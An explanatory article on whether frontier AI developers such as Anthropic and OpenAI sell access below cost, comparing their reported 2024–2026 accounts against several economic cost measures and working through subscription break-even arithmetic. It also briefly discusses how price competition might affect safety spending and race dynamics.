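# Below-Cost Pricing of Frontier AI and Its Effects on Competition, Safety Spending and the Race Between Developers

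## What selling AI access below cost means

Below-cost pricing means selling a product for less than the seller spends to supply it. Critics often make this charge against the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* set out the popular version in March 2026, saying that AI companies hook users with low prices that will not last while investors cover the losses, much as investors once did for Uber rides. Whether the charge is true depends on which product the customer buys and which of the company's costs are counted, because the same price can be above one measure of cost and below another.

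### The products and the sellers

The best-known sellers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini and runs it on its own chips in its own data centres. Google can draw on the profits of a large established company, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

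These companies spend most of their money on training and inference. Training produces a model over weeks or months by using very large collections of text and other data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost is the cost of serving customers. Both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

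The unit of sale is the token, a piece of text that is usually a few letters or a short word, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* (August 2026). The three companies charge five to six times as much for output tokens, which the model produces, as for input tokens, which the customer sends.

Developers offer their models in four ways. One is metered access, in which business customers and programmers use a model through a programming interface (an API) and pay by the token. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from November 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs six cents. A software agent that reads files, edits them and checks its own work may make many such requests for a single task, so spending can rise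 without any new users.

A flat-rate plan is a subscription with a fixed monthly fee and a usage limit. Anthropic's plans for individuals cost $20, $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers on the same plan pay the same fee however much of their allowance they use, but the developer's cost of serving each one depends on that use. Large organisations often pay a fee for each employee plus the metered rate for usage.

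Free users pay nothing, but the developer still pays to run the model for every answer. The developer may hope to convert them into subscribers or show them advertisements.

Anyone may download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release models this way, and independent companies such as Fireworks sell access to them. These hosts did not pay for the training, so they can sustain a price close to the cost of inference. Matching that price is harder for a developer that trained its own model, because it also has to recover the cost of training.

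### Five measures of cost

Economists and competition authorities define cost in several ways, so a price can be above cost by one definition and below it by another. The International Competition Network, an association of competition agencies, gives the fullest plain account of these definitions in a manual for its members, *Unilateral Conduct Workbook Chapter 4* (2012).

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, which for AI is one more token or request. If the company has idle chips, the extra cost is little more than electricity, but if every chip is busy, the company must find more capacity, which makes the extra unit expensive. Authorities seldom use marginal cost because it is hard to measure.

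Average variable cost is the usual substitute. It is the total of all costs that rise and fall with output, divided by the number of units sold. For AI, these are mainly inference costs, plus small items such as customer support. The related figure in company accounts is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A positive gross margin roughly means that the average price is above average variable cost.

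Average avoidable cost covers what the company would have saved by not producing a particular quantity or not taking a particular step. It includes fixed costs if the company took them on only for that purpose. If a developer leases an extra data centre to serve the customers a price cut brings in, the lease is an avoidable cost of the price cut.

Long-run average incremental cost is the average of everything a company spends to offer a product, including development work done before the first sale. For a frontier model, it includes inference, the training run and the experiments behind that run. The International Competition Network notes that some favour this measure for products with large fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as software and medicines. AI models fit that description well.

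Average total cost is all of a company's costs, including research on future models and head-office expenses, divided by its total output. Economists also include a reasonable return to shareholders, which ordinary accounts leave out, so by their definition a company that reports zero profit is selling below average total cost.

Sorting real expenses under these headings takes judgement. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's costs in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a paper for the research group Epoch AI. They had to divide staff pay between running models and research, and with little evidence to use, they assumed that staff split the same way as compute. Free use was harder to classify, because the compute that serves free users looks like a cost of inference but is also OpenAI's main way of advertising. They eventually counted it as inference, which gives a lower gross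 margin than counting it as marketing would, though the company's overall profit is the same either way.

Whether a price is below cost also depends on the period over which cost is measured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that data-centre capacity takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a developer decides how much compute to buy before it knows the demand. The chips that run inference are therefore a fixed cost over a month but a variable one over three years. Amodei added that when demand exceeds the forecast, serving customers leaves less compute for research. The true cost of another request then includes the research that the company puts off.

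### Why training is hard to place

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading AI usage as a commodity, takes the standard view that training is a one-time fixed investment and inference is a continuing marginal cost. This is right for a single model. Once the developer has trained it, the training cost is sunk, meaning that no later decision can recover it. Selling at any price above the cost of inference then leaves the company better off than not selling at all, even if sales never cover the cost of training.

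But frontier models do not last long. Sevilla and colleagues compare them to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". GPT-5, for example, was OpenAI's leading model for about four months. Amodei said developers keep training because one that stopped and lived off its current model would fall behind and lose its demand. Patel guessed that such a developer's profits would last two months. Developers pay to train each model only once, but they must train a new one every few months to keep their customers, so over several years training is much like a recurring expense.

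It is defensible either to count training costs or to leave them out, depending on the question. Past training costs don't affect whether a particular sale makes sense today, but judging whether a company could stay at the frontier on today's prices requires counting the cost of training still to come.

One model usually serves metered customers, subscribers and free users, so its training is a common cost of all three products. Long-run incremental cost includes that training if the product is defined as the model, but not if it is defined as the $20 subscription, because the company would have paid for the training even without the subscription. The International Competition Network warns that any division of a shared cost among products is partly arbitrary.

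### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells 100 units of model use in a year at a price of 1 each, for revenue of 100. It spends 40 on inference, 50 on training the current model and 60 on research for the next one. This example leaves out salaries, marketing and any return to shareholders.

The company has 60 left from 100 in revenue after paying for inference, a gross margin of 60%. It has 10 left after also paying to train the current model, so revenue from that model has covered its costs. Research on the next model turns this into a loss of 50.

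| Cost measure | What it includes here | Cost per unit | Price of 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | One more unit of inference | About 0.40; less with idle chips, more at full capacity | Usually above |
| Average variable cost | Inference | 0.40 | Above |
| Average avoidable cost, for selling the finished model | Inference | 0.40 | Above |
| Average avoidable cost, for staying at the frontier | Inference and next-model research | 1.00 | Equal |
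| Long-run average incremental cost of the current model | Inference and current training | 0.90 | Above |
| Average total cost | Everything | 1.50 | Below |

Amodei described the same pattern to Patel using his own illustrative numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion after training costs. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training its successor. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. He has an interest in describing the business this way, and the description depends on treating the $10 billion as an investment in future sales. A sceptic would reply that if the company needs each new model just to keep its existing customers, the $10 billion is part of the cost of serving them. Who is right depends on what the next model will earn, which nobody can determine from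 this year's accounts.

According to a claim in Axios, an AI company effectively loses money on every complex query. If the cost of a query means only inference, this is false for the invented company, which takes in 1 on each sale and spends 0.40 to serve it. The claim is true only if the cost of each query also includes a share of all the research. If the price fell to 0.30, the claim would be true even counting only inference, and each additional sale would add to the loss. An average can also hide such losses, because metered customers may pay well above the cost of inference while heavy subscribers pay well below it.

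### What below-cost pricing is often confused with

Falling prices are not evidence of below-cost pricing if costs are falling too. PYMNTS cites a Stanford University estimate that the price of using a model of GPT-3.5's ability fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. More efficient chips and software can lower the cost of providing the same level of ability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an empirical study of token prices, found that prices halved every 1.10 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market, both faster than the two-year pace of Moore's law for computer chips. Prices for the most capable models did not fall as fast. Either better engineering or a price war could explain the rapid decline among the cheapest models, and distinguishing between them requires data on costs as well as prices.

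Young companies often lose money without trying to drive out rivals, because they pay for development before they have many customers. Sevilla and colleagues call it standard for investors in fast-growing technology firms to accept early losses. The International Competition Network adds that a promotion may pay for itself through follow-on sales, and that a shop may lose money on one item because it earns more on the other things customers buy. It reserves the term predatory pricing for low prices meant to drive out or weaken competitors to the point where consumers end up worse off. Courts use the cost measures above to help distinguish predatory pricing from ordinary discounts.

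Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for much the same thing when differences in cost do not explain the gap. A subscriber who uses the whole monthly allowance may pay far less per token than a business on metered access, but this does not mean the subscription is sold below cost. Some discounts at least partly reflect lower costs. Anthropic charges less for work that can wait, according to Sacra, and such work can run on chips that would otherwise stand idle.

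### Three kinds of safety spending

Safety spending is the money, compute and staff time that a developer devotes to making its models less dangerous, plus the delays it accepts for that purpose. It takes three forms, which appear in different parts of the developer's accounts.

Fixed safety spending covers safety research, evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and security against model theft. It does not grow with each request. If the company in the example spends 5 on evaluations, its gross margin stays at 60%, and the cost of those evaluations per unit sold falls as sales grow.

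Per-use safety spending, which pays for monitoring and filtering requests and answers, is part of average variable cost. In the example, filters that add 5 to the inference bill cut the gross margin to 55%, and doubling sales would roughly double the bill.

Delaying a release, for instance to finish testing, does not appear in the accounts as an expense because its cost is lost revenue. If the invented model has ten months on the market before a rival's release makes it obsolete, a month's delay loses about 10 in revenue and saves about 4 in inference, so it costs the company about 6. A month's delay takes a larger share of a model's earnings when the model has a shorter life.

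### From low prices to a faster race

The argument that cheap access makes AI more dangerous rests on five linked claims. Developers sell below cost. Investors fund the losses because they expect recoupment, which means recovering those losses through higher profits later. Rivals without such backing close, sell themselves or stop building frontier models. The remaining developers earn thin margins, so they spend less on safety. Finally, race dynamics intensify, meaning each developer feels more pressure to move faster because rivals may get ahead.

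The middle steps of this chain are in some tension. If rivals leave, the survivors should be able to raise prices and widen their margins, especially where switching costs (what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier) are high. Margins are thin during a price war, and any recoupment comes afterwards, so the argument has to specify which period it describes. The later claims also do not depend entirely on the first, because ordinary competition can make margins thin even when every price is above cost.

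Developers report feeling pressure in the AI race. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes things harder for itself through its safety work. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report of that name, describes a trade-off between reaching the market quickly and testing thoroughly. Neither source attributes this pressure to below-cost prices, and developers would have reason to hurry even if every customer paid the full cost.

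## What company accounts show about prices and costs

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic nearly covered all its operating costs, including research on future models. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in its latest audited year. Yet both companies appear to collect more from customers than they spend on inference. That comparison combines metered access, subscriptions and free use, so either company could still be losing money on one of them.

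### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add the third quarter. The table gives the results as Sacra and the financial press reported them. The first-quarter cost figures come from subtraction.

| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
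| All operating costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the past seven. Two items account for most of the subsequent return to a loss.

The larger was $5 billion of short-term compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Capacity bought at short notice costs much more, and it made up about half of the compute bill in the third quarter. Anthropic spent an extra 32 cents on compute for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and an extra 80 cents between the second and third. Some of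 that spending was on training, so neither figure is the marginal cost of a token, but the increase is what one would expect if Anthropic's existing capacity were full.

The other item was a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. The charge involved no cash and is unrelated to the cost of answering requests. Without it, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin that excludes both donations and pay in shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this margin fell from 19% to 15%, mostly because compute became more expensive, and that price cuts also had some effect on revenue.

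The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 under a note that would convert into $100 of shares today. If the company's value triples before the conversion, the company owes the investor shares worth $300, and accounting rules record the $200 increase as a loss. Anthropic's notes produced losses of this kind because its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. According to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026), a further $8.8 billion in the first half came from the same sort of accounting. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they end up with a smaller share of the company, but the loss grows when investors value Anthropic more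 highly and would be the same at any token price.

Anthropic's cash flow was more favourable than its profit. Its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, after using a net $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

### How much of the compute bill is inference

Anthropic reports a single figure for compute and infrastructure that covers both training and inference, so Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin. The ratio does give a rough minimum, because inference cannot cost more than all compute combined. If all the compute had been used for inference, Anthropic would still have kept 52% of its revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The true gross margin is higher if the figure includes any training.

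The floor's one weak point is that it may leave out the fees Anthropic pays to cloud marketplaces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their marketplaces, which bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company. If the companies kept a fifth of each sale and Anthropic recorded that fee outside its compute costs, the third-quarter floor would drop to about a third. Even then, the average price would be well above average variable cost.

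In 2024, however, Anthropic appears to have been selling below average variable cost. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company's gross margin that year was minus 94%, which means it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, an investigation by Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, put Anthropic's bill from Amazon alone at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, more than the $2.5 billion in revenue that the prospectus later gave for the same months. But that bill may have included training, and by December 2025 Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% for the year.

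### What the 85% margin measures

The day after the filing, analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, put Anthropic's inference gross margin at 85%, its compute margin at 41% and its incremental gross margin (the share it keeps of each additional dollar of revenue) at nearly 90%. Xu (许) cautions in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese news report on their discussion, that these measures are not interchangeable and that none is the company's profit margin. The 85% in the headline of The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* appears to be the same inference margin.

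An inference margin of 85% means that Anthropic spends 15 cents running its models for every dollar it earns from them. The margin excludes training costs, research salaries, marketing and administration. The 41% figure probably also subtracts training compute, since it is close to the 42% left after all compute in the third quarter. An 85% margin on second-quarter revenue would put inference at about $1.7 billion, leaving $3.8 billion of the compute bill for training, experiments and other infrastructure. SemiAnalysis's figures therefore imply that Anthropic uses roughly a third of its compute budget to serve customers.

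A rise in Anthropic's margin from 40% to 85% within a year is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimates of its revenue from inference. SemiAnalysis estimated that each megawatt of data-centre capacity used for inference brought Anthropic about $16 million in 2025 and more than $60 million by October 2026. If inference takes 15% of the later figure, a megawatt costs about $9 million a year to run. At the same cost, $16 million of revenue would have given a margin of about 44% in 2025, close to the 40% Anthropic expected. Better chips, more efficient software and models for which customers will pay more could all have helped Anthropic earn nearly four times as much from the same capacity. This check is rough because the cost and revenue estimates both come from SemiAnalysis.

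Other analysts estimated lower gross margins because they attributed more compute to serving customers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the prospectus became public, inferred a margin of about 44% for the second quarter from data on compute. At either 44% or 85%, the average price would be above the cost of inference.

The nearly 90% incremental margin is more doubtful, because SemiAnalysis produced the figure before the amended filing showed how much short-term compute Anthropic had bought. The figure could still be right for inference if most of the new capacity went to training, but the published accounts do not separate training from inference.

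### OpenAI's results

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Its most detailed figures come from audited documents that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, as described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026).

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
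| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what it sells (its "cost of revenue"), was 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Research alone cost more than OpenAI's revenue in both years, so the company would have lost money even if inference had been free. As at Anthropic, the net loss is a poor guide to prices, because changes in the value of convertible interests and similar instruments added $41.55 billion to OpenAI's losses in 2025.

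The Information reported different margins for OpenAI: 40% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, against a forecast of 46%. It attributed the shortfall to cloud costs that grew faster than revenue. Anthropic's expected margin of 40% for 2025 was also below its earlier goal, by ten percentage points. OpenAI's margin rises between the two years in the audited accounts but falls in The Information's figures. Different treatment of free users could explain this only if OpenAI changed its method between the two years. Moving the cost of free users from inference to marketing would raise the margin in both years, but the audited margin is lower than The Information's in 2024 and higher in 2025.

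OpenAI's audited figures have no separate line for the cost of serving free users. Of its payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier in 2025, OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, $10.59 billion under research and development and only $527 million under sales and marketing. If Microsoft's data centres served most free users, OpenAI cannot have recorded more than $527 million of that cost under marketing, and it probably recorded most of it under cost of revenue. In that case the margin on paying customers alone is above 43%, because cost of revenue also includes most of the cost of free users. If other suppliers served the free users, more of the cost could be in marketing.

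If OpenAI had spent nothing on advertising or sales staff, and all $5.73 billion of its sales and marketing expense was inference for free users, adding that to cost of revenue would give $13.23 billion. This is slightly more than revenue, for a gross margin of minus 1%. So unless OpenAI recorded free use as research, its average revenue in 2025 was at least roughly equal to the cost of inference, and may have been well above it.

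OpenAI's spending fell from $3.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $2.60 in 2025. Revenue also beat the company's $10 billion target (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Less information is available for 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about minus 122%. That is a loss of roughly $7 billion, or $1.22 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost 35 cents per dollar of revenue in the same quarter.

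### The two companies against the cost measures

Dividing a measure of each company's costs by its revenue gives the cost per dollar of revenue. A figure below $1 means that revenue exceeded that cost, so the company's average price covered it.

| Cost per dollar of revenue | Anthropic, second quarter 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (close to average variable cost) | At most $0.48; $0.15 on SemiAnalysis's margin | At most $0.58 | $0.57 in the audited accounts; $0.67 on The Information's margin |
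| Inference and training compute | $0.48 | $0.58 | About $1.27 in payments to Microsoft alone |
| All operating costs (average total cost, before any return to shareholders) | $0.92 | $1.03 | $2.60 |

The middle row is the closest approximation to long-run average incremental cost available from public figures. Omitting researchers' salaries makes it too low, while including compute for models not yet on sale makes it too high. For OpenAI, the row also depends on Zitron's belief that the research payments to Microsoft were mostly for training.

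A competition authority that compared prices with average variable cost would find little evidence of below-cost pricing at either company as a whole, so it would have to examine individual products. An investor who wants to know whether a company can sustain its present prices needs the bottom row. Anthropic passed break-even in one quarter and fell just short of it in the next. OpenAI would have needed 2.6 times its 2025 revenue, with no increase in costs, to break even.

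### The sceptics' case

Sceptics accept most of these numbers but dispute what they mean. Some of their doubts concern the price of compute. The companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity to Anthropic also resell its models, and some of them own part of it, including Google, one of its largest suppliers. Such a supplier could accept a low price for compute because it gains when Anthropic grows, and part of the subsidy would then appear in the supplier's accounts rather than Anthropic's. Outsiders could not check this when Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in November 2026, because Anthropic had not filed its main compute contracts with the prospectus. The high price of short-term capacity shows that Anthropic's margins depend on its long-term deals, but it is weak evidence of a subsidy because any supplier will charge less to a customer who commits for years.

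Accounting choices also affect the result. The adjusted margins leave out pay in shares, a real cost to shareholders, whose stake in the company shrinks. Anthropic is shifting from buying cloud services to leasing equipment itself. It records the cost of a cloud service as the capacity becomes available, but spreads the cost of leased equipment over time, much as it would for an investment. Strauss and O'Reilly warn that this changes what reported profit means, so a better margin next year may partly reflect the new method. They want regulators to require AI developers to report token volumes and the revenue and cost per token, much as oil producers report barrels.

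Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calls Anthropic "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig". In the first half of 2026 the company earned $1.1 billion in interest on cash from its investors, more than its operating loss of about $700 million, and that income will disappear as the cash runs out. The interest does improve the net result, as Kedrosky says, but operating profit excludes it, so it does not affect the comparisons of price and cost above.

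His stronger point is that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which supports the view of training as a recurring cost. An inference margin of 85% is therefore a poor guide to whether the business can last. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) similarly takes the revenue figure to mean that each expensive generation of models has to attract enough new demand to pay for itself.

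Anthropic's operating results already include the cost of training new models. Lorica himself points out that the second-quarter profit of $974 million is what remained after paying it. Recurring training costs therefore count against the 85% figure but don't change that quarter's profit. They matter more for future profits, because the next generation of models may cost more to train, and competition from open-weight models may force prices down before that generation has earned back its cost.

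Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic has used very little of its investors' money. By the middle of 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion. If investors had been paying for cheap tokens on a large scale, more of the money would be gone. Anthropic used about $10 billion of it, compared with about $21 billion in revenue between the start of 2023 and June 2026, so the outside funding was substantial in the early years and has been small since. This argument does not apply to OpenAI, which had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025 alone.

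PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) says that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders fund the difference. Company accounts cannot show whether this is true, because the claim concerns the cheapest offers rather than the average. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage and 21% from subscriptions, but the accounts give no separate margin for either group.

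### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers' model businesses are harder to assess. Google sells Gemini on its own but also builds it into Search, Android and its office software, so there is no single price to compare with the cost of running it. According to Sacra, Google's own chips may also make inference cheaper for it than for a company that rents capacity. A low Gemini price is therefore weak evidence that Google is selling it at a loss.

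Meta is a clearer case of below-cost pricing. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and then Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model. Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* that Meta makes no money directly from either. It would have to recover the cost of developing them from its other businesses.

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of Grok. In October 2026, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) credits to its AI business. This does not show that Grok makes money, because SpaceX also sells compute to Anthropic (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and a profit from renting out data centres would appear in the same business.

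DeepSeek has published more about the cost of inference than most of its larger rivals, though its figures are old. In March 2025 it reported that serving its V3 and R1 models for one day cost $87,072, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. If DeepSeek had charged its R1 price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, a margin of about 85%. Its real revenue was much lower because V3 was priced below R1, the website and app were free, and it offered discounts at night. Like SemiAnalysis's figure for Anthropic, the calculation leaves out training and staff.

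## Subscriptions, free use and introductory prices

Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to cover the cost of inference on average, but a flat-rate plan can lose money on its heaviest users and still profit from the rest.

Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, and a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs the developer $100 in inference. A light user who uses 5% of the allowance costs $5 and leaves a profit of $15, while a heavy user who uses all of it causes a loss of $80. If 90 of every 100 subscribers are light users and 10 are heavy users, the developer makes $1,350 on the light users and loses $800 on the heavy ones, for a profit of $550. With 20 heavy users in every 100, the plan loses $400. It breaks even whenever average use is 20% of the allowance.

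Sudip Roy, a former director of inference at the AI developer Cohere, also says in Longport's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained!* that developers set subscription prices expecting customers to use less than they are allowed. But a fixed fee appeals most to people who plan to use a lot. The data scientist Max Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets*, describes moving from the $20 to the $100 plan for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because he kept reaching the cheaper plan's limits.

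### How much use a plan allows

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until it reached the weekly limits, then calculated what the tokens would have cost at metered rates. According to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026), the $200 ChatGPT plan provided up to about $14,000 of use a month and the $200 Claude plan about $8,000.

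The $14,000 is what OpenAI would have charged a metered customer for the same tokens, including its margin, though TechSpot's headline treats it as a cost to OpenAI. If inference costs a quarter of the metered price, full use of the plan costs OpenAI $3,500. Few people who pay $200 would have bought that many tokens at the metered rate, so the $14,000 is not lost revenue either.

Even so, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance almost certainly costs more than the fee. Codesota (2026) calculates that a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan would break even only if inference cost 1.4% of the metered price or less. SemiAnalysis's most favourable estimate for Anthropic is that inference costs 15% of revenue, about ten times that break-even figure. Codesota concludes that metered margins must be enormous, but this assumes that developers do not lose money on their heaviest subscribers, which is the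 point in dispute.

### The break-even point

A subscriber who uses a share *u* of a plan's limit consumes tokens worth *u* × *V* at metered prices, where *V* is the value of full use. If inference costs a fraction *c* of the metered price, serving that subscriber costs *u* × *V* × *c*. The plan breaks even when this equals the fee, *F*:

*u* = *F* ÷ (*V* × *c*)

SemiAnalysis put the break-even point at roughly 10% of the limit for the $200 Claude plan and 5.7% for the $200 ChatGPT plan. Solving the formula for *c* gives 200 ÷ (8,000 × 0.10) = 0.25 for Claude and 200 ÷ (14,000 × 0.057) ≈ 0.25 for ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis therefore assumed that inference costs both companies a quarter of the metered price, and OpenAI's break-even point is lower only because its limits are more generous.

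The table applies the formula to all six plans, using the fees and full-use values that Codesota lists from the June test. It adds a pessimistic case, in which inference costs half the metered price, and an optimistic one based on the 15% estimate.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Full use at metered prices | Break-even if inference costs 25% | If 50% | If 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% | 10% | 33% |
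| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% | 5.7% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% | 5.7% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% | 2.9% | 9.5% |

For Anthropic in June, it was reasonable to assume that inference cost a quarter of the full metered price. A month earlier, *AI Value Capture* (Dylan Patel and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, had put the company's inference margin at 70%, which means inference cost 30% of revenue. That revenue included discounted subscriptions, so the cost should have been somewhat below 30% of the full metered price. The assumption is less secure for OpenAI, whose audited cost of revenue was 57% of revenue in 2025, though that probably included most of the cost of serving free users.

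### How much subscribers use

Some of the evidence comes from enthusiasts. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, checked his last 30 days of use on two $100 plans, one from each company. The tokens would have cost about $1,200 at Anthropic's metered prices and $980 at OpenAI's. Under the June limits, that was 60% of his Claude allowance and 28% of his ChatGPT allowance. If inference costs a quarter of the metered price, Anthropic spent about $300 to serve him and OpenAI about $245, so both lost money. Both would have lost money even at 15%. Willison calls himself a moderately heavy user. Woolf regularly used up his weekly allowance on the $100 Codex plan, which would cost OpenAI about $875 a month at June's limits, again assuming a quarter of the metered price.

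Office workers use far less. Enterprise users who do not write code spend under $75 a month on average, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Enterprise customers pay metered rates, so someone who used as much on a $20 Claude plan would consume at most 19% of the limit, just under the 20% break-even point. Subscribers may well use more than this, because an extra request costs them nothing until they reach the limit.

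Megalaa, Kan and Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated in October 2026 that subscriptions as a whole bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of its inference compute (*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*). They call these numbers rough. If they are right, Anthropic earns about a sixth as much revenue from a chip serving subscribers as from one serving other customers.

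That is a large discount, but it does not show that Anthropic loses money on subscriptions. At an inference margin of 85%, Anthropic spends $15 on inference for every $100 of revenue. If subscribers account for 40% of that spending, or $6, and $10 of the revenue, they more than cover their inference costs. The next table repeats the calculation for the other published margins and for Sacra's higher estimate that subscriptions made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

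| Anthropic's overall margin | Cost of serving subscribers, per $100 of total revenue | Result if subscribers pay $10 | Result if they pay $21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (SemiAnalysis, October) | $6 | $4 profit | $15 profit |
| 70% (SemiAnalysis, May) | $12 | $2 loss | $9 profit |
| 44% (PitchBook, second quarter) | $22 | $12 loss | $1 loss |

The last column may be too favourable. If SemiAnalysis reached its 10% by leaving out some plans, it probably left out their compute too, and the true share of compute would be higher than 40%. But SemiAnalysis's October figures imply that Anthropic's subscriptions, taken together, cover the cost of their inference. At an 85% margin, they would make a loss only if they consumed more than two-thirds of inference compute. Megalaa and colleagues call the plans "highly subsidized", but the comparison that supports this description is with metered prices.

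The plans look worse if Anthropic has no spare chips, because serving a subscriber then means either turning away a metered customer who would pay about six times as much or renting capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. No comparable breakdown is public for OpenAI, but subscriptions make up a larger part of its revenue, so losses on heavy users would reduce its overall margin more.

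### Changing limits instead of prices

A developer can change what a subscriber pays per token by changing the usage limit instead of the fee. Halving the limit doubles the price per token for someone who had been using all of it, though a light user may never notice.

In its October test, SemiAnalysis tried to track such changes by sending repeated requests designed to use mostly one type of token, such as input or output, and measuring how far the plan's usage meter moved. It found that the plans do not count usage in proportion to metered prices, so the same $200 plan is worth more with some models and tasks than with others. It also found that the June ranking had reversed, and that Anthropic's plans now offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's. OpenAI had by then halved the usage in its $200 plan, but that explains only part of the reversal. The June break-even points are therefore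 out of date for both companies.

Competition has led AI companies to both loosen and tighten usage limits. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans through outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which had strained its compute. People who wanted to keep using those tools with Claude had to pay metered rates, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* says that around the same time, tighter limits and worse performance at Anthropic sent developers back to OpenAI, which had new capacity coming.

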